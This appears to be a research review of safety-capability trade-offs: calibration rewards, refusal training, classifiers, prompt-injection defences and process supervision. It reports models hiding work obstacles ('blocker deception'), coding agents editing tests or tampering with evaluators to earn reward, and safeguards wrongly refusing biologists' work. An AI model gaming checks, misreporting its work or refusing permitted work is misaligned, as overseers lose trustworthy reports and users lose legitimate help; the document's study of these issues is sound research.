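Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly is better than admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess.

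The proposed remedy is to tell the model how much an error costs. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

$$E=p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would score 0.6 points on average.

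### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a similar incentive into training. Their model gives an answer along with a confidence q, and the reward is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

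$$E[R]=p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model states its confidence honestly. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Finding an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and stating 80%, raises the expected reward to 0.64, so the model still has an incentive to be accurate.

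Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward depended only on the squared gap, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Too much weight on calibration creates the same problem. With double weight on the squared gap, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

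Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models exploited flawed rewards in this way on practical datasets, while sound rewards resisted it. They also prove that the calibration reward and the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues belong to one family. The calibration reward is a weighted average of the penalty rule over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on threshold t. A model that states 60% confidence is scored as if it had faced the question at every threshold, answering at those below 60% and abstaining at those above.

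Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using either this reward or a reward for correctness alone. Some copies were trained on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of these questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Other copies were trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE.

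| Training and test questions | Before training | Correctness reward | Calibration reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

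This is a better test of overlap than most of the RLHF experiments because it compares the safety-relevant reward with a capability reward from the same starting point. Calibration improved in every row. Accuracy ranged from 1.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher than with the correctness reward, with no consistent direction. The calibration reward seems to add usefulness with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. On unfamiliar questions, confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average.

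Better calibration required more computing. On HotpotQA, the calibrated model's replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness, because it also wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, replies averaged 113 tokens and ECE rose to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's 0.37. The researchers fine-tuned one variant on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics. This variant had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

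Calibration can also improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave more accurate results than an ordinary majority vote. This works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. The blanket 60% in the ten-answer example would give every vote equal weight, so the result would be the same as an ordinary majority vote. The ability to tell good answers from bad is closer to a capability than calibration is, and the Brier score rewards both.

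Researchers were still refining the method in 2026. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), on agents that use tools such as search, points out that right and wrong answers earn the same reward when given with 0% confidence. One of its remedies is to cut the weight on the squared gap to a third, so that right answers always earn more than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that training can reinforce only the confidence values a model produces, so a model that nearly always gives 95% confidence has few chances to learn when to give 40%. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence estimates from the reasoning process to those for the final answer, and aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

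### The cost of abstaining

OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results show that accuracy scores can fail to reflect a large reduction in errors.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini's overall accuracy is two percentage points higher. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With a penalty of one point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

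*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that changed only the method of answering. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives percentages before and after this change. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

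| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

For each right answer a model lost, it also gave roughly two to four fewer wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But every model's accuracy fell, and the researchers write that this "impedes adoption". The method also more than doubles the computation per question, which by Leike's measure is an alignment tax of over 100%. He thought a tax of 10% might be prohibitive.

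When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the result reversed, and the checking method scored higher for all four models at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the checking method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better never to answer. However, users seldom state a penalty, and the researchers acknowledge that the usual test is closer to real use in that respect.

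Models released earlier in 2026 varied widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the questions they missed.

### Honesty about unfinished work

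A wrong answer on a factual test doesn't show whether the model was mistaken or dishonest. To test honesty, an evaluator needs to compare what the model reports with what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly covers hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users in separate chapters. Its deception tests include coding tasks and a broken search tool.

In September 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had canceled the release because the model fell short of safety standards. If the report is right, better honesty training would have let OpenAI release the model, a commercial benefit separate from any effect on its test scores.

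OpenAI released the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". A newer model can evidently be less honest in some respects, and a company may release it knowing this if it considers the problem tolerable.

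Such omissions make a model less useful, because a customer who can't trust a report of finished work has to check all of the work. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore report many of these obstacles when told to, which suggests the problem is more a lack of honesty than a lack of ability.

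## Training experiments on robustness and refusal

A model that is accurate and honest in ordinary use can still fail when someone tries to make it fail. Robustness means keeping the intended behaviour when inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary. Researchers first measured how much performance models lose when made robust in studies of image recognition, where an attacker can alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make the model give a confident wrong answer.

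### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train the model on altered pictures. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\;E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the picture. The set Δ contains the changes the attacker can make, which might be limited to small shifts in each pixel. Each training step searches for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed picture.

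Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that training models on the hardest version of each picture helped them with ordinary pictures when training data was scarce, especially for handwritten digits. With more data the benefit shrank, and eventually models trained this way did worse on ordinary pictures than normally trained ones.

They then constructed an example in which no amount of data removes the conflict. Every item belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre slightly towards the correct class. With 10,000 weak features centred at 0.03 or −0.03, each one points to the right class only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so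 it points to the right class 99.9% of the time, and a normally trained model will rely on it.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the strong feature is still easy to read, but the weak features all centre on the wrong side, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. A classifier therefore has to give up almost five points of ordinary accuracy to be robust.

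Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. To be right in the 5% of cases where the strong feature misleads, a classifier has to follow the weak features, and an attacked item with a correct strong feature looks exactly like one of those cases. Following the strong feature in the misleading cases is an error, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can do so in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the other 95% of items, or 19% of all items. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%.

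### When adversarial examples improved accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used altered pictures to raise ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Clean and altered pictures produce different statistics, so statistics computed from a mixture of the two fit neither.

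The AdvProp method keeps two sets of normalisation statistics and shares nearly everything else. For each batch of clean pictures, it generates altered copies, passes the clean pictures through the main normalisation and the copies through the auxiliary one, and trains the shared weights on both losses. The finished network does not need the auxiliary set, so it is no larger than an ordinary one. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with changes in percentage points.

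| Network | Normal training | Mixed training, shared statistics | AdvProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | +0.6 | +0.7 |

The gains were larger on difficult pictures. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on a set of naturally confusing photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on pictures stripped of their normal textures.

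These results don't refute Tsipras and colleagues, because AdvProp aimed for accuracy and no attacker had designed its test pictures to fool the finished network. The conflict remained inside the network. Xie and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 83.3% with the auxiliary statistics, instead of 85.2%. The smallest network in the family lost 3.4 points in the same test.

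AdvProp also requires a lot of computing. With the strongest standard setting, each step needs five passes through the network to build the altered pictures and two to learn from them, compared with one in normal training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped severely when AdvProp used only as much computing as normal training.

Both results are old, and their percentages don't carry over to language models. They suggest that a trade-off is most likely when a model must withstand attacks in actual use and has to give up informative clues to do so. The trade-off seems to be weaker when the attacks are mild, the network is large or the data is scarce.

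### Refusal training and reasoning

For a language model, robustness includes refusing a harmful request however the user phrases it. Refusal training changes weights that the model also uses for mathematics and science. Anthropic's large models of 2022 mostly kept their test scores after this training, but reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did worse in experiments.

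In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning an ordinary assistant on worked solutions. They fine-tuned it again on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the data five times. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, where each response was a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, where the thinking was long. The reasoning score below is the average over three mathematics and science tests, and the harm score is the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

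| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary assistant | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than the assistant it came from. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also improved safety less. SafeChain was also tested on two other models, with mixed results. A version of DeepSeek's model answered two fewer of the 198 science test questions correctly, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO scored eight points lower and gave slightly more harmful answers.

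The cause is hard to identify because the comparison is with the original reasoning model. A model trained only on short, fixed thinking may learn to stop thinking early on any subject. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short answers would separate that effect from the effect of refusing.

Later work supports the idea that much of the damage comes from the form of the training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, blamed the mismatch between safety examples written by other models and the target model's usual writing. They had the target model rewrite the examples in its own words before training. On a smaller model, training on the original DirectRefusal dataset cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version left it at 48.7%. The share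 of safe responses was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, but it added only 3.4 points with another safety dataset. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to recognise harm.

If refusing takes so little learning, a large change to the weights is unnecessary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze the original weights and trained only a small addition to them:

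$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W is one of the model's weight matrices, α is a scaling constant, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the rank of the change. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns gets 8,192 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Rank 1 was enough to match the safety of full fine-tuning on three models while keeping reasoning close to the original, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others. The method did not work as well on an ordinary assistant. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

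Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackled the conflict during training itself. At each step, the safety examples give one gradient, g_s, which determines how the weights should change, and the reasoning examples give another, g_r. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

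With two weights, for example, g_r might be (0, 1) and g_s might be (3, −1). Their dot product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). It still changes the first weight but no longer changes the second, where it conflicted with the reasoning gradient.

A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. A model twice the size gained half a point on the same mathematics, coding and knowledge tests. Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax. They are nearly right on those averages, but the smaller model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

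But the safety training still made the model less useful by increasing wrong refusals. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, these rose from 4.7% to 22.3% even with training designed to prevent them, and to 47.7% without that training. Ordinary users send fewer such prompts, so they would notice a smaller change, but a reasoning benchmark would not measure it at all.

A model can still be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and finds that the three safest are all reasoning models. The developers of those three could combine safety and reasoning throughout training, whereas Huang and colleagues added refusals at the end.

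### Safeguards outside the model

A developer can also add a separate safeguard without changing the model's weights. This can't reduce the model's capabilities, but it can make the product less useful by blocking legitimate requests or making each reply more expensive.

Anthropic guards its models with classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and replies for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Their prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts to find a jailbreak that worked across a whole set of dangerous questions. It also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

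A later version, covering only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed for replies by 23.7%. A version with wider coverage refused about 1.74%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then reduced the amount of computing the classifiers need. The table shows computing relative to the older type of classifier, not to the model that the classifier protects. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

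| System | Computing | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older type | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one if needed | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row is a simple formula applied to values that the protected model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. If the older type added roughly 24% to the computation needed for a reply, as in the first study, the new system adds less than 1%. There is less evidence for greater security, since the last three rows rest on two, five and one serious weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's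 models, discusses the same arrangement, in which checks that need little computation run before those that need more.

Safeguards that rarely trigger on average can still block a small group of users often. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its deliberately cautious safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but they affected biologists much more. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that it accepted wrongly blocking many biology questions, which went to a less capable model, so that it could offer Fable 5 to people in other fields. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work such as virology.

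Security specialists had similar trouble. In cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), the researcher Matt Suiche complained that asking for secure code could trigger Fable's safeguards, though he thought it reasonable to start strict and loosen later. The next version, Fable 5.1, was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. Its safeguards blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than those of the company's Opus 5. Greater capability can therefore lead a developer to block more legitimate uses, even as the safeguards improve.

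Models also differ in how often they wrongly refuse, and safety alone doesn't explain the differences. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models declined to assess biological sequences. Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 declined 76.4% of the toxins, which could differ from Sonnet's rate by chance, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 declined no sequences of either kind. A laboratory would lose far less legitimate work with Opus than with Sonnet, for a similar refusal rate on toxins.

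### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

Software agents also face prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file to make an agent that reads it do something its user never asked for. Researchers measure how often these attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

The attacks do damage even by the second measure. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged that planted instructions had taken over an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. Task success fell from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 72.5% to 60.2% for Google's Gemma-3-27B. A defence that prevented this would make the agents more useful wherever attacks are common.

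Defences vary widely in how much they impair agents when there is no attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's success rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a system called Argus lowered the success rates of four models by an average of only 0.7 points and added negligible delay. Argus usually stops only the offending process or connection, so the agent can notice the failure and find another way to finish the task. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a defence with seven custom rules blocked every attack in its tests and interfered little with 123 ordinary tasks.

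Those ordinary tasks may be too easy a test. A user might reasonably tell an agent to open a colleague's email and follow the instructions in it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 34 of 41 defences can't handle tasks of this kind, because they accept instructions only from the user's prompt. It also finds that 33 of the 41 need extra computation.

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on what the agent has access to, because access affects how much harm a takeover can do. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks contain a planted instruction and a fifth of those would take over an undefended agent, which is close to the average in *INFUSE*. A defence that stops them all prevents two takeovers per thousand tasks. If it lowers task success by 0.7 percentage points, it loses seven completed tasks per thousand. It is then worthwhile when a takeover does more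 than 3.5 times as much harm as a completed task does good. If it lowers task success by 35.1 points, a takeover would have to do more than about 175 times as much harm.

An agent that summarises public news may not need either defence. For an agent that can pay invoices, a takeover could easily cost more than 3.5 completed tasks are worth, and the owner might not use the agent without protection. A benchmark with no attacker records only the seven lost tasks. A defence can slightly lower the agent's score without making it more capable, yet let its owner trust it with work that was previously too risky. A safeguard can also make a model less useful to people whose legitimate work resembles what it blocks, as Fable 5's did for biologists.

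## Training experiments on reasoning steps and reward exploitation

An AI system can go wrong even without an attacker if its training rewarded something other than the intended task. In mathematics, it is easiest to reward the final answer, which a program can check. Researchers call this outcome supervision. In process supervision, a person or another model rates each step of the written reasoning.

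Suppose a café buys five boxes of 12 eggs and uses 18 eggs, and a model has to work out how many are left. It writes:

- 5 × 12 = 50
- 50 − 18 = 42

Suppose a model calculates 5 × 12 − 18 by writing 5 × 12 = 50, then 50 − 18 = 42. The first result is ten too low and the second is ten too high, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, which makes the same bad arithmetic more likely next time. Process supervision marks the first line wrong.

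*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, 2022) gives two safety reasons for judging each reasoning step. People can endorse only steps they understand, so training favours reasoning they can check. Judging steps also weakens a model's incentive to tamper with the feedback. An assistant trained to maximise overall user satisfaction might learn to nudge users towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action by itself, a later change in what users want doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it.

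The drawback is that someone has to know what a good step looks like. A program can score a finished chip layout on its area and power use, but judging the design decisions along the way takes an expert.

### Early results in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the imitation covers every step. Each version wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human raters then checked solutions with correct final answers for bad steps.

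| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with bad reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

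Models trained only on final answers and models trained on human solutions get nearly the same share of problems right. But with majority voting, the answer-only model reached about 150 right answers per thousand problems by faulty reasoning, compared with about 90 for the model trained on human solutions. In one case, the answer-only model got the right number of face masks after asserting that "there are 2 days in a day". These counts are rough. Faulty reasoning was estimated to lie behind 19.8% of the answer-only model's right answers, but that share would be 7.9% if both raters had to spot a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

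The reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well as the one trained on step labels. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched labels based on final answers, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the result, but in other work bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report.

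Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's labellers had judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct})$$

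If it gave "5 × 12 = 50" a 4% chance of being correct, the egg solution could score at most 0.04. A sound solution whose two steps had 98% and 95% chances of being correct would score 0.93.

Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The step reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent exams, the step reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. Because the two models had different training data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed and a large reward model replaced the human labellers. Step labels also gave better results than outcome labels in that experiment.

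Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds the qualification "at least in the math domain". Even this narrower claim goes beyond what the experiment measured, because the reward model was never used to train the model that wrote the solutions, and the scores count only correct final answers, including any reached by bad reasoning. A LessWrong post with the same title also objects that the results concern capability and bear on safety only by analogy.

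Process supervision also cost more money, so by that measure its alignment tax was positive. A program can check MATH answers almost for free, whereas OpenAI collected over a million step labels from people before discarding some.

### Whether developers still reward steps

*The case for a negative alignment tax* describes OpenAI's o1 models as the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and alignment. OpenAI's documents don't support the claim that it trained o1 this way.

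OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes large-scale reinforcement learning that improved the model's reasoning, but mentions no reward for individual steps. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and wrote that it therefore could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" into it. That wording does not rule out rewarding correct steps. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) makes such rewards less likely, because it states that the company put no direct supervision on the reasoning of two later models, in line with its principles since the launch of o1-preview. The forum claim is probably wrong, but it could still be true, since OpenAI has never published the exact details of o1, as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) points out.

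The post cites a real safety improvement. On one jailbreak test, the score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed its safety gains to teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them. Capability helped safety here, but this isn't evidence about rewarding reasoning steps.

OpenAI's reason for not training the reasoning directly is also a safety argument, but it conflicts with the 2022 argument. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it does next, and developers would then learn less from reading it.

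Outcome rewards seem to have become more common than step rewards elsewhere too. In the Tencent-led study *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues write that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on outcome rewards and that step scores are often noisy. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model trained to judge steps can itself be gamed.

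Researchers still pursue the idea, but they now look for ways to label steps without people. One approach rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Leading developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether any of them uses such methods. Still, the history suggests that raising capability in one experiment isn't enough to make a safety technique standard practice.

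### Coding agents that alter the tests

Outcome rewards allow reward exploitation, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program that miscalculates sales tax. The tests compare the program's output with the correct amounts, and training gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The agent can correct the calculation, or it can edit the tests so they always pass. Both earn the same reward, but if the agent edits the tests, the company gets a program that still miscalculates the tax and a report that every test passed.

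Telling agents not to cheat helps only somewhat. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), instructing agents not to replace missing software components with fakes made this less common, but some agents broke rules they had just quoted.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies reward exploitation in a small setting built so that the researchers can tell exactly when a model cheats. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can edit both. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while the researchers separately check whether its answer solves the original puzzle.

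When they trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of those were cheats. Several more models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one with 7 billion parameters eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. Honest solving declined as cheating increased, so the exploit was displacing a real skill.

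Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on that model:

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict instruction not to alter the test | Under 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Under 20% | About 40% |
| Instruction to cheat during training, removed afterwards | Under 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | Under 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
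| Removing the cheats from the imitation data | Near zero | About 78% |

The penalty works by changing which strategy pays. An honest solution earns 1, a cheat earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0. If the model can solve a puzzle with probability s, an honest attempt earns s on average, so honesty pays better when

$$s>1-p$$

With a penalty of 0.25, the model must be able to solve the puzzle more than 75% of the time for honest attempts to have a higher expected reward than cheating. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold falls to 25%. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more, but even at 0.75, the model gets a reward of 0.25 for cheating on a puzzle it can't solve and nothing for an honest attempt.

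The penalty was easy to apply because every cheat in this game requires editing a file, and a simple comparison of the files reveals the edit, but real projects allow subtler cheats.

The habit also spread to other work. The model was tested on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a second language model as monitor. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the monitor flagged 3% as cheats before any of this training and 38% afterwards. The model cheated in new ways, such as copying the expected outputs into the program. Raising the penalty in the puzzle game lowered the HumanEval figure to 15%, still five times the original rate.

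These tests cover only coding, so they don't show whether the remedies prevent deception or other misbehaviour elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide wider misalignment, which appears only in particular contexts. This is especially worrying for a remedy in which developers tell the model to cheat during training and later drop the instruction.

Customers want reward exploitation fixed because they are paying for software that works, and safety researchers do because a model that learns to pass the check without doing what was asked may exploit human oversight in the same way. In the puzzle game, the best remedy made the model more honest and better at the task. The tax was therefore strongly negative when measured by real success, but positive when measured by tests passed, because the cheating model passed nearly all of them.

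Developers can also change the environment so that cheating no longer helps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found attempts to tamper with the evaluation software in about 8% of a Qwen model's runs on coding tasks. In a hardened environment, 41% of those runs succeeded, compared with about 60% of all runs. Part of the gap may arise because agents tamper when they are already stuck.

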